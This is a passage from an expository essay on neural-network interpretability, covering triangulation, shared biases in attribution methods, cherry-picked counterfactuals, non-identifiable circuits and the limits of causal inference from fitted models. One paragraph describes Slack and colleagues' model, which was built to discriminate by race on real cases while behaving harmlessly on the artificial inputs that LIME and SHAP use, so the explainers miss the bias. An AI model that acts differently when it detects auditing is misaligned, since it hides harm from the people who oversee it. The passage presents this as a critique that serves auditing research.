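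Harris illustrates the problem with a detective who questions people about a murder. In one room, everyone has agreed to give the same answer, so questioning a second person is pointless. Methods that must agree for algebraic reasons are like the people in this room. In another room, at most one person saw the crime, and the detective doesn't know who. If the people there haven't colluded, each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the real witness would name that suspect too.

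The second room resembles a common situation in interpretation. Researchers disagree about how Shapley values should treat an absent input, and the two main definitions may not both suit the question. But if fever scores highest under both, a researcher who only wants to know which input ranks first doesn't have to choose between them.

Epidemiologists have developed a more demanding practice called triangulation. Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith, who set it out in 2016, ask researchers to study one causal question with methods whose main biases are different and unrelated, and to state which way each bias would push the result. Agreement is especially convincing if the biases push in opposite directions.

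Research on breastfeeding gives a good example. In a British study, breastfed children had higher IQs, lower blood pressure and a lower body mass index, but their families were also better off on average. In Pelotas, a city in Brazil, breastfeeding had little connection with wealth. The association with IQ remained there, but the other two largely disappeared. A randomised trial in Belarus promoted breastfeeding in some hospitals but not others. Children from the hospitals that promoted it had higher IQ scores at age six, but no reduction in blood pressure or body mass index. Family wealth could explain the British results, but it is a poor explanation for the IQ differences in the other two studies.

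These studies observed different children in different circumstances. Analyses of one network can come close to triangulation only for a claim about that network, and only if their biases are unrelated.

### What analyses of one network share

Every analysis of a fitted network depends on the same training data, including any misleading pattern such as the low death rate of asthmatics, and on the same set of weights. If training had started from different random values, the network might have relied on other inputs, and no analysis of the existing network would reveal this.

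Many methods have two further things in common. They run the network on inputs unlike any in its training data, and they change one input while leaving the others alone, as if the inputs varied independently. Consider again the hospital where a fever and a fast pulse always occur together and half of the patients have both. Suppose the true outcome is 1 for those patients and 0 for the rest, and the network is

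h = x₂ + 4 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

where x₁ is fever and x₂ is pulse. Its predictions are perfect: 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for patients with neither. For a fever with a normal pulse it outputs 2, but no patient has that combination. Four analyses give these results:

| Analysis | Fever | Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence (change in average output as the input goes from 0 to 1) | 1 | 0 |
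| Permutation importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values for a patient with both symptoms, with (0, 0) as the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for the same patient and baseline | 0 | 1 |

Three methods rank fever first because they all use the network's output for the impossible patient with only a fever. Integrated gradients gives the opposite ranking because its path raises both symptoms together. For every real patient, x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the neuron that receives the fever is always off, and deleting the fever input from the network would not change any of these patients' predictions.

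The first three results correctly describe how h behaves when someone changes fever and pulse separately, and are misleading only as an account of how the network makes its actual predictions. In Schupbach's terms, integrated gradients is the method that can discriminate between that account and its rival, the impossible patient.

Experiments inside a network have a similar problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a geometric example. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). One input produces the values (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). If an experimenter copies the first neuron's value from the first run into the second, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that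 enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and found that all three moved internal states away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate pathways that are normally idle, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Several experiments could then support the same wrong account.

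Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim, as it did for h. Grant and colleagues also partly remedy the shifts by penalising unnatural states while fitting the intervention method. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the shifts without making the interventions less accurate. It addresses one shared source of error, but can't correct flaws in the training data.

Even accurate explanations of single predictions may reveal little about other predictions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify a random sample of other cases. The paper proves that a gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP scores are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. These results extend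 to finite collections of explanations.

Explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its slopes are small and change slowly. Even if ten methods agree about one patient, a doctor needs to know something like this about the model before applying their conclusion to the next patient.

### Agreement by selection or design

An analyst can also create agreement by leaving out the methods that disagree. Suppose she runs ten independent methods, with the same detection and false-positive rates as before, and reports only three that gave positive results. If the claim is false, at least three of the ten will be positive about 62% of the time, whereas three methods chosen in advance would all be positive only 2.7% of the time. A reader who knows that she ran seven other methods, but not what they found, should therefore raise the probability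 of the claim from 0.5 to 0.62, not to 0.95. Readers can't make this correction unless they know about the other seven.

The analyst can get many results to choose from with just one method, by changing its settings. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible. He tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked two more years. He leaves out a shorter explanation, that she would have got it if she had been a man.

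Bob has cherry-picked by the paper's definition, because another available explanation ranks higher on his own criterion. But he could hide this by choosing the criterion afterwards. In another of the paper's examples, two reasonable-sounding criteria lead to different explanations. The explanation with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender, while the one with the smallest total change, after rescaling, does not. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to detect cherry-picking, because valid explanations normally differ from one another by more than cherry-picking changes them.

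They recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than relying on detection afterwards. For claims of agreement, that would mean naming the methods and settings before running them and reporting every result.

Someone can also build a model to mislead the methods, as Dylan Slack and colleagues did in 2020. They exploited the fact that LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial cases that often look unlike real ones. Their model made biased decisions about real people, using race for example, but switched to a harmless input whenever it detected an artificial case. LIME and SHAP have different formulas and theoretical justifications, but both could then produce explanations that made the model look unbiased.

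### Schuster and Boge's criteria

Schuster and Boge propose a formal test for explanations of neural networks. It begins with each method separately and compares methods only afterwards. Let z be a case, meaning an input together with the network's output, and let X(z) and Y(z) be the explanations that two methods give for it. The function d measures the difference between two explanations, and d′ the difference between two cases. A translation φ puts the second method's results into the same form as the first's, for example by turning Shapley values into a heat map. In slightly simplified notation, the criteria are:

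| Requirement | Formal version |
|---|---|
| A method explains similar cases similarly | If d′(z₁, z₂) < a, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < b |
| A method explains different cases differently | If d′(z₁, z₂) > a′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > b′ |
| Two methods explain the same case in the same way | d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < c |
| Two methods don't match when they explain different cases | If d′(z₁, z₂) > e, then d(X(z₁), φ(Y(z₂))) > c′ |

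Parallel criteria compare networks instead of cases. The thresholds depend on the context. Two different cases should sometimes get the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version of the second and fourth requirements, in which such matches only have to be rare.

Popular methods fail several of these requirements. The saliency maps that looked similar for trained and untrained networks fail the requirement to explain different networks differently. In another study, adding a constant to the inputs changed several kinds of map even though the predictions stayed the same. Cynthia Rudin gives an example in which the maps for two completely different predictions about one image are almost identical.

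The most valuable part of the proposal is that it requires different explanations in different cases. Methods that gave a positive result for every network would agree perfectly, but their false-positive rate would equal their detection rate, so their likelihood ratio would be 1. We can detect this problem by checking whether the methods' results change when they should, but not by checking agreement alone.

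A good explanation may not have to meet all the criteria, however. The gradient-times-input scores for the two-symptom network g jump at the point where the neuron switches on, so the method fails the first criterion, but it gives the slopes correctly. Schuster and Boge could fairly reply that such a fragile explanation isn't much use, but then the criterion measures usefulness rather than truth.

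Requiring methods to agree has a similar weakness. Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree about g, and no translation can fix this in general, because the same Shapley values can correspond to different integrated gradients. If we swap the weights of the two symptoms, the Shapley values stay at 0.5 each, while the integrated gradients change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.33 and 0.67. Neither method is wrong, but they fail the test unless the threshold is loose enough to ignore the difference.

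Passing the test doesn't make an explanation correct either. For example, a useless method could multiply each input by one plus the network's output. Its scores would change gradually from case to case, give different cases different scores, and nearly always differ between networks. A second method that doubled these scores would agree perfectly with the first after translation. But on f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), the first method would give a patient with both symptoms a score of 4 for each, although fever counts twice as much as pulse.

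Schuster and Boge accept this limit. They present the criteria as necessary and say that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. They acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual and that the experiments they cite show only that failing a criterion is a bad sign. Nobody has yet measured how strongly passing the criteria correlates with being correct, and they leave that to future benchmarks with known answers. They are too pessimistic in calling consistency the only generally available way to make explanations more trustworthy, since such benchmarks are another way.

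More seriously, none of the criteria tests whether the methods' errors are independent, although the argument starts from Levins's independent lies. Schuster and Boge suggest that SHAP, LIME and saliency maps have different sources of error, but Slack's model shows that SHAP and LIME share at least one. The hospital network raises the same problem, since partial dependence and permutation importance both rank fever first. If someone swapped fever and pulse in the formula for h, both would rank pulse first. Both methods therefore respond to changes in the network, and they could both pass the test and still give a misleading account of its predictions. Adding integrated gradients would expose the problem, but the criteria give a researcher no reason to add it. Schupbach's account does, because integrated gradients would disagree with the other two methods if the impossible patient were responsible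 for their result.

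## Several explanations for one network, several networks for one dataset

Several analyses can all be right about a network, with independent errors, and still leave more than one account of it standing. The right account is then not identifiable, which in statistics means that different answers would produce the same data. Take again the hospital where a fever (x₁) and a fast pulse (x₂) always occur together, and suppose that a model predicts risk as

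risk = ax₁ + bx₂

Patients with both symptoms get a risk of a + b, and patients with neither get 0. The hospital's records therefore determine the sum a + b, but not a or b individually. A million more patients of the same kind wouldn't help separate the two, but a few with a fever and a normal pulse would. Ordinary statistical uncertainty, by contrast, shrinks as data accumulate.

A researcher trying to learn how a fitted network works can face the same problem. The data are then the network's activity, and the unknown is how it computes its output.

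### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets standard criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. An explanation had to identify where the computation happens and what each part does. They searched for explanations in two ways.

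In one search, researchers first looked for where a network's computation happens. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, ran what was left on its own, and found 85 circuits that still gave every answer correctly. For each circuit, they then chose a cut-off above which each neuron counts as on, and looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

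The staircase network gives an idea of how there can be so many. Its neuron h₁ is active when at least one switch is on, and h₂ when both are. Two rules for the output fit equally well:

| h₁ | h₂ | Lamp | Rule 1: h₁ on and h₂ off | Rule 2: exactly one of h₁ and h₂ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | off |
| on | off | on | on | on |
| on | on | off | off | off |
| off | on | never occurs | off | on |

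The rules differ only when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. No setting of the switches produces that combination, but an experimenter can produce it by turning both switches on and then setting h₁ to 0. The output is then 0 − 2 = −2 and the lamp stays off, so Rule 1 is right.

Much of the count may come from ambiguities of this kind. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network. They fall into six groups of four. Within each group, the cut-offs are the same and the gates differ only on combinations that never occur, but each group places the cut-offs differently.

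The other search started with two logical formulas for XOR, and the researchers looked for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps of each. Excluding redundant variants, they found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula. The evidence therefore didn't determine which formula the network used or which neurons carried it out.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers had to skip circuits that kept most of the network.

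When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and then levelled off. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which have many tasks, are less ambiguous than their size suggests.

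The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, so they isolated the last few layers, which had three neurons each except for the output layer, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, any of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

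### Swapping states between runs

To match a formula to neurons, Méloux and colleagues used a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. It compares the network with a proposed algorithm, one intermediate step at a time:

1. Run both on one input, the source, and record the value of the intermediate step in each.
2. Run both on another input, the base, but replace the intermediate value with the recorded one.
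3. Check whether the two outputs match.

The score is the share of all pairs of inputs for which they do:

IIA = (1/N²) × Σ [A(b, with v from s) = F(b, with v from s)]

Here N is the number of possible inputs, b is the base, s is the source, v is the intermediate value, and A and F are the outputs of the algorithm and the fitted network. The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

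A score of 1 sounds conclusive because it requires the algorithm to predict the effect of every swap. But a rival algorithm may predict the same effects. Suppose the staircase network has one more neuron, c, at the front:

c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₁ = ReLU(c)

h₂ = ReLU(c − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The lamp is on if y is above ½. On one explanation, c counts the switches that are on, and the later neurons compute whether the count is one. On another, c already contains the answer, since 1 means that the switches differ and 0 or 2 means that they match, and the later neurons pass this on. Everything after c depends only on c, so replacing c's value with its value from the source run always produces the source run's answer. Both explanations predict this for all 16 pairs of inputs, and both score 1.

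An earlier experiment distinguishes these accounts. It replaces h₂ with 0 while both switches are on, and 0 is the value h₂ has when both are off. The switches match in both cases, so if h₂ only passed on whether they match, the replacement should not change the output. But the output becomes 2 and the lamp comes on. The later neurons therefore do part of the comparison, as the counting account implies.

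### Alignment maps that do the calculation

In larger networks, an intermediate step is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, usually linear, that translates a layer's activity into new coordinates so that some coordinates represent only that step. They swap the values of those coordinates and translate the result back into activity.

Without that restriction, the map can be any reversible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

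If a layer still contains the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would do and select activity that makes the network output the result. The map is then doing the calculation, so we learn nothing from the perfect score about how the network does it.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. They used the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Flexible maps reached 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

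Two of Sutter and colleagues' results are more encouraging. With linear maps, the scores during training roughly followed a model's ability to do the task. Flexible maps scored low on names that weren't in the maps' training data, so testing a map on new kinds of cases can expose at least some false matches. Restricting maps to linear ones also helps, but only if the network stores the information linearly. They lean towards thinking it does for this task, but say they can't justify that formally.

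### Gaps in the evidence and redundant mechanisms

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this experiment and distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What to do about it |
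|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings | Repeat the analysis, report the uncertainty, and correct for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Report how badly it fits |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Permit fewer kinds of explanation, or run more revealing experiments |
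| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | State the quantity measured, and compare the result with that from a network known to lack the mechanism |

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and traces it to two sources. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as with fever and pulse in the hospital. It mainly affects methods that look for predictive patterns, such as probes and relevance scores. The paper recommends restricting which explanations count, for example by allowing only simple ones.

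The other source is overdetermination, where the network really does contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects methods that delete or replace parts of a network. The paper's example is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the circuit without A can't reproduce. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit without B, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

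Experiments are the better remedy because they add evidence, while restrictions add assumptions. If at least one candidate is exactly right, more experiments can only shorten the list of candidates that fit perfectly. In the hospital example, requiring a and b to be equal makes both identifiable, but it isn't evidence that fever and pulse matter equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and asks researchers to report such restrictions as assumptions.

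*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) makes a similar request. For instance, researchers who use activation patching often assume that the components they chose account for every causal route to the output, and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route. Readers can't judge their causal claims without knowing that they depend on these assumptions.

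### Larger models

Networks with a handful of neurons may be a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem may not carry over, but say that someone would then have to show why it disappears. Later work found that at least part of it remains.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same name-completion task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96. With the model's other connections switched off, each circuit chose the right name every time.

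This shows that both circuits can do the task, but not that the intact model uses both. The search picks a working circuit from an enormous number of possible ones, so it could assemble one that plays little part in the model's normal operation. The two circuits also aren't simply spare copies of each other. Removing only the first circuit's connections reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained.

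*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the 20 connections ranked most important for the task destroyed most of the behaviour in four language models, which suggests a compact core that the models can't do without. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because a connection can be essential to the model as it normally runs even if a fresh search could build a working circuit without it.

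Two circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models that did use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

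So there can be far more circuits than rival explanations. Some of the 85 circuits for XOR may also be variants of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting circuits several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which is a sensible precaution against mistaking one arbitrary variant for the mechanism.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, counted alternative circuits within a small group of neurons. He used two-step questions. For example, to reach the answer Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, a model must first identify Simba, the hero. For each question, he picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model favor the intermediate answer, Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

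A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. Among the questions on which the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases below a certain level of confidence and in 4 of 13 above it. Yavuz chose that level after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions. It is plausible, however, because a smaller change can overturn a narrow preference.

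### Equally accurate models

Ambiguity also arises earlier, when a researcher fits a model to data. Suppose that in the hospital, the true outcome is 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest. Every model with a + b = 1 then predicts every patient's outcome perfectly.

Which of these models a researcher gets depends on where training starts. The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to the error and the value of its input. Since the two inputs are always equal, a and b always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays as it was at the start. Three starting points give three models:

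| Starting values of a and b | Fitted values | Score for fever | Score for pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are for a patient with both symptoms, compared with one who has neither. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values with a fixed baseline and single-input removal all give exactly these numbers, because each model is linear. All four methods score fever more than twice as high as pulse in the first model, and pulse four times as high as fever in the second. Their perfect agreement on one model doesn't reveal that another equally accurate model would reverse the ranking.

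Something like this happens with real data. In 2022, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, repeatedly trained networks of the same design to recognise handwritten digits or to detect excess fluid in chest X-rays. They changed only details such as the random seed and the order of the training examples. For one digit network, accuracy stayed within a fraction of a point of 99.2% across seeds. To compare the explanations, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a set of SHAP or integrated-gradients scores came from, and defined

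consistency = 1 − 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of networks. If the classifier can only guess, consistency is 1, and if it is always right, consistency is 0. The neural networks averaged about 33%, compared with 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of model whose training depends much less on chance.

The 33% consistency shows that the explanations differ, but not by how much, because a classifier can learn to recognise small but systematic differences. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of each explanation changed.

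*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between different types of model that gave the same yes-or-no predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. In one example, two models both classed a defendant as high risk, but prior convictions mattered most in one and age in the other.

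SHAP scores from models based on decision trees tended to agree with one another, and agreed much less with scores from linear models. One reason is that a linear model can't represent interactions. Its SHAP score for an input is the weight times the input's difference from its average, whatever the other inputs are. In a tree-based model, the score for education can depend on how much experience someone has. Thackshanaramana argues that if the true relationship contains an interaction, this gap persists however much data there is.

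Two models can make "the same predictions" in this sense even if one puts someone's risk at 51% and the other at 99%, because both class that person as high risk. If SHAP scores are computed in the same way, then apart from sampling error they depend only on the model's function and the reference data. Models with different scores must therefore be different functions, even if their yes-or-no answers match. The result is a reason for caution about choosing a model by its classifications alone, but it is weaker evidence about models whose predicted probabilities also match.

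### What refitting adds

Retraining a model from new starting values can reveal that several models fit the data equally well. In the hospital example, retraining two or three times would be enough to show that the records don't determine how important fever is relative to pulse.

Stable results are harder to interpret. If every refit started with both weights at zero, every model would end with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The refits would agree perfectly, but only because the training algorithm treats the two inputs alike. Stability across seeds therefore rules out the random seed as the explanation for a result, but not other explanations, such as the training algorithm. Thackshanaramana found perfect agreement between models of the same type trained on the same split of the data, so someone who refitted only one type would have missed most of the disagreement.

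It makes sense to vary the starting values, the order of the data and the type of model, and to report the range of results. In the hospital table, the score for fever ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, but the scores for the two symptoms always add up to 1. The records do support the claim that the two symptoms together raise the predicted risk by 1. Scoring correlated inputs as a group often gives a less detailed but more dependable answer.

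### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers hope to rule out more of the competing explanations by judging each one on several criteria. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024), which draws on neuroscience and recommends testing an explanation at several levels of description. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a similar idea, checking its circuits with two further causal tests to avoid accepting one that looks faithful on a single measure by chance.

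Adding criteria helps only if some of the rival explanations fail them. Chen and colleagues' two circuits each reproduced the behaviour, used less than 4% of the model's connections, and reduced the model to chance performance when removed, so these three reasonable criteria gave no basis for choosing between them. A better way to choose a test is to take two particular explanations and find an experiment for which they predict different results, as with the swap of h₂ in the staircase lamp example.

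A more radical reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. On this pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network. There is a partial precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so nobody needs to choose between them. But rival explanations of a network often make different predictions about some experiment, as the two accounts of the lamp did, which makes them more like competing theories than two versions of one theory.

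The pragmatic view is reasonable for modest goals. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer to one question can use any group of neurons that does it. Preventing a behaviour altogether is harder, because the engineer needs to know about every mechanism that can produce it.

Prediction can also require the right model when conditions change. Suppose the hospital starts giving patients a drug that removes their fever but leaves their pulse fast. The three models in the table, which agreed about every earlier patient, now predict risks of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 for the same patient. At most one can be right, and the old records don't show which.

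## Why a faithful account of the network can be wrong about causes

A researcher can be completely wrong about causes in the world even if her analyses detect something real about the network, their errors are independent, and only one account of the network fits the results.

Take a network so simple that there is nothing left to dispute about it. Let x be the level of a protein in a patient's blood and y the severity of a disease. Both are standardised, meaning that they are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.6. Two different worlds could produce such data. In the formulas, u and v are independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1:

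| World | Protein | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The protein worsens the disease | x = u | y = 0.6x + 0.8v |
| The disease raises the protein | x = 0.6y + 0.8u | y = v |

Records from the two worlds are statistically identical. In both, the best prediction of y is 0.6x, so a well-fitted network will compute 0.6x. For a patient with x = 1, compared with an average patient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and single-input removal all give 0.6. Shuffling x raises the squared error by 0.72 in either world. But if a drug lowered the protein by one standard deviation, severity would fall by 0.6 in the first world and stay the same in the second.

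The drug could even do harm. Suppose an inherited trait z, also with a variance of 1, affects both variables:

x = 0.9z + 0.44u

y = z − 0.3x + 0.67v

The correlation is still 0.6 and the network still computes 0.6x, but lowering the protein now makes the disease worse by 0.3. The researcher can't tell whether the drug will help, even though she fully understands how her network works.

### Why more analyses don't help

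As with the two aspirin worlds, if two causal structures imply the same data, any analysis of a network fitted to those data is equally likely to give a particular result under both:

P(results | first structure) / P(results | second structure) = 1

This likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many analyses the researcher adds.

This is worse than a shared flaw, which a better-chosen method can expose. No analysis of the network can expose this problem, including those that intervene on the network. Setting x to 2 gives an output of 1.2 in all three worlds. To tell them apart, the researcher needs an experiment on patients, or assumptions about how the data arose. (With noise that isn't normally distributed, such assumptions sometimes reveal the direction of cause in the records themselves.)

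### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the problem in the protein example is general. The paper represents the world as a structural causal model, which has one rule for each variable, setting its value from other variables and background factors, and gives the probabilities of those background factors. Each row of the table above is a small model of this kind.

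A complete structural causal model determines the answer to every question on Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every model, the answers from a lower level leave some higher-level questions open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions, because for every model there is another with the same associations in which interventions have different effects.

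One of their examples has a treatment and four equally common types of patient, labelled here for convenience:

| Type | Gets the treatment | Recovers if treated | Recovers if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

Half of the treated patients (types A and D) recover, and so do half of the untreated patients (types B and C). The records look as if two separate coin flips had decided treatment and recovery. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the treatment cures type B patients, who never receive it. A network trained on these records, with treatment as its only input, would output 50% for everyone. Every analysis would correctly find that the network ignores the treatment, but a researcher who concluded from this that the treatment has no effect would abandon a useful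 medicine.

In another of their examples, which reverses the aspirin case, a drug that does more harm than good looks beneficial because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease. In the records, 74% of patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

The theorem rules out inferring causes from data alone, but Bareinboim and colleagues stress that data combined with assumptions about the causal graph can be enough.

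Because of this limit, even a large network that can approximate practically any function won't necessarily learn the world's actual mechanisms, however much observational data it is trained on. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why, using neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose rules are themselves neural networks. For any world whose variables have finitely many possible values, some neural causal model gives the right answers on all three levels. But fitting such a model to observational records ensures only that it matches the records, and for almost every world, other neural causal models match them equally well and predict different effects.

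An ordinary prediction network is even less informative about causes, because it doesn't model how its inputs arise. The formula 0.6x doesn't specify whether the protein or the disease comes first.

### Suppressor variables

A network can also improve its predictions by using an input that, unlike the one in the protein example, is unrelated to the outcome. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. Age is one in the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure.

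*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple case. One input is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly. The weights of 1 and −1 make the inputs look equally important, although x₂ contains no information about s. Similarly, a sound engineer could remove traffic noise from a voice recording by subtracting the recording from a second microphone that picks up only the traffic.

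Wilming and colleagues analyse a version in which the subtraction can't be perfect. The outcome y is 1 or −1, equally often, and the inputs are

x₁ = y + e₁

x₂ = e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed noise. In one of their settings, the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Since x₂ consists only of noise, anyone who guesses y from x₂ alone will be right half the time.

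But x₂ does carry information about e₁. The best estimate of e₁ from x₂ is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, times x₂:

0.8 × (0.894 / 0.707) × x₂ = 1.01x₂

Subtracting this from x₁ leaves y plus noise with a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²), or 0.29, where before it was 0.8. The best rule is therefore to answer 1 whenever x₁ − 1.01x₂ is positive. This is right in 97% of cases, compared with 87% for the best rule that uses only x₁. Wilming and colleagues rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which changes no decisions:

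f = 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂

A network with a single neuron can compute this. Indirect, relevance-based and counterfactual control analyses all give x₂ a substantial role:

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values at (1, 1), with the average case (0, 0) as baseline | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Smallest change to (1, 0) that reaches the boundary between the two answers | −0.49 | +0.50 |
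| Real effect on y of changing the input | 0 | 0 |

Everything above the last row is correct about the network. The last row has two zeros because y helps to produce x₁, and x₂ only shares noise with x₁. So someone who reads the scores as causes would mistake both an effect of the outcome (x₁) and an input unrelated to the outcome (x₂) for causes of it.

Keeping only the highest-ranked input wouldn't reliably remove the suppressor. If the variances are 1 and 0.15 and the correlation is −0.8, the weights are 0.44 and 0.90, and the suppressor ranks first. *Feature salience* (2026) cites benchmark results indicating that the problem also occurs in nonlinear models.

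An input can be "relevant" because it is associated with the outcome, because it improves predictions, or because changing it changes the outcome. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance as the largest difference that setting the input to one value rather than another can make to the distribution of outcomes. Here x₁ is associated with the outcome and improves predictions, while x₂ only improves predictions. The treatment for the four types of patient is not associated with the outcome and does not improve predictions, but it is the only one of the three that changes the outcome.

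### Breakfast and diabetes

A suppressor can easily look like a protective factor. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, although their doctor has told them not to. Their blood glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

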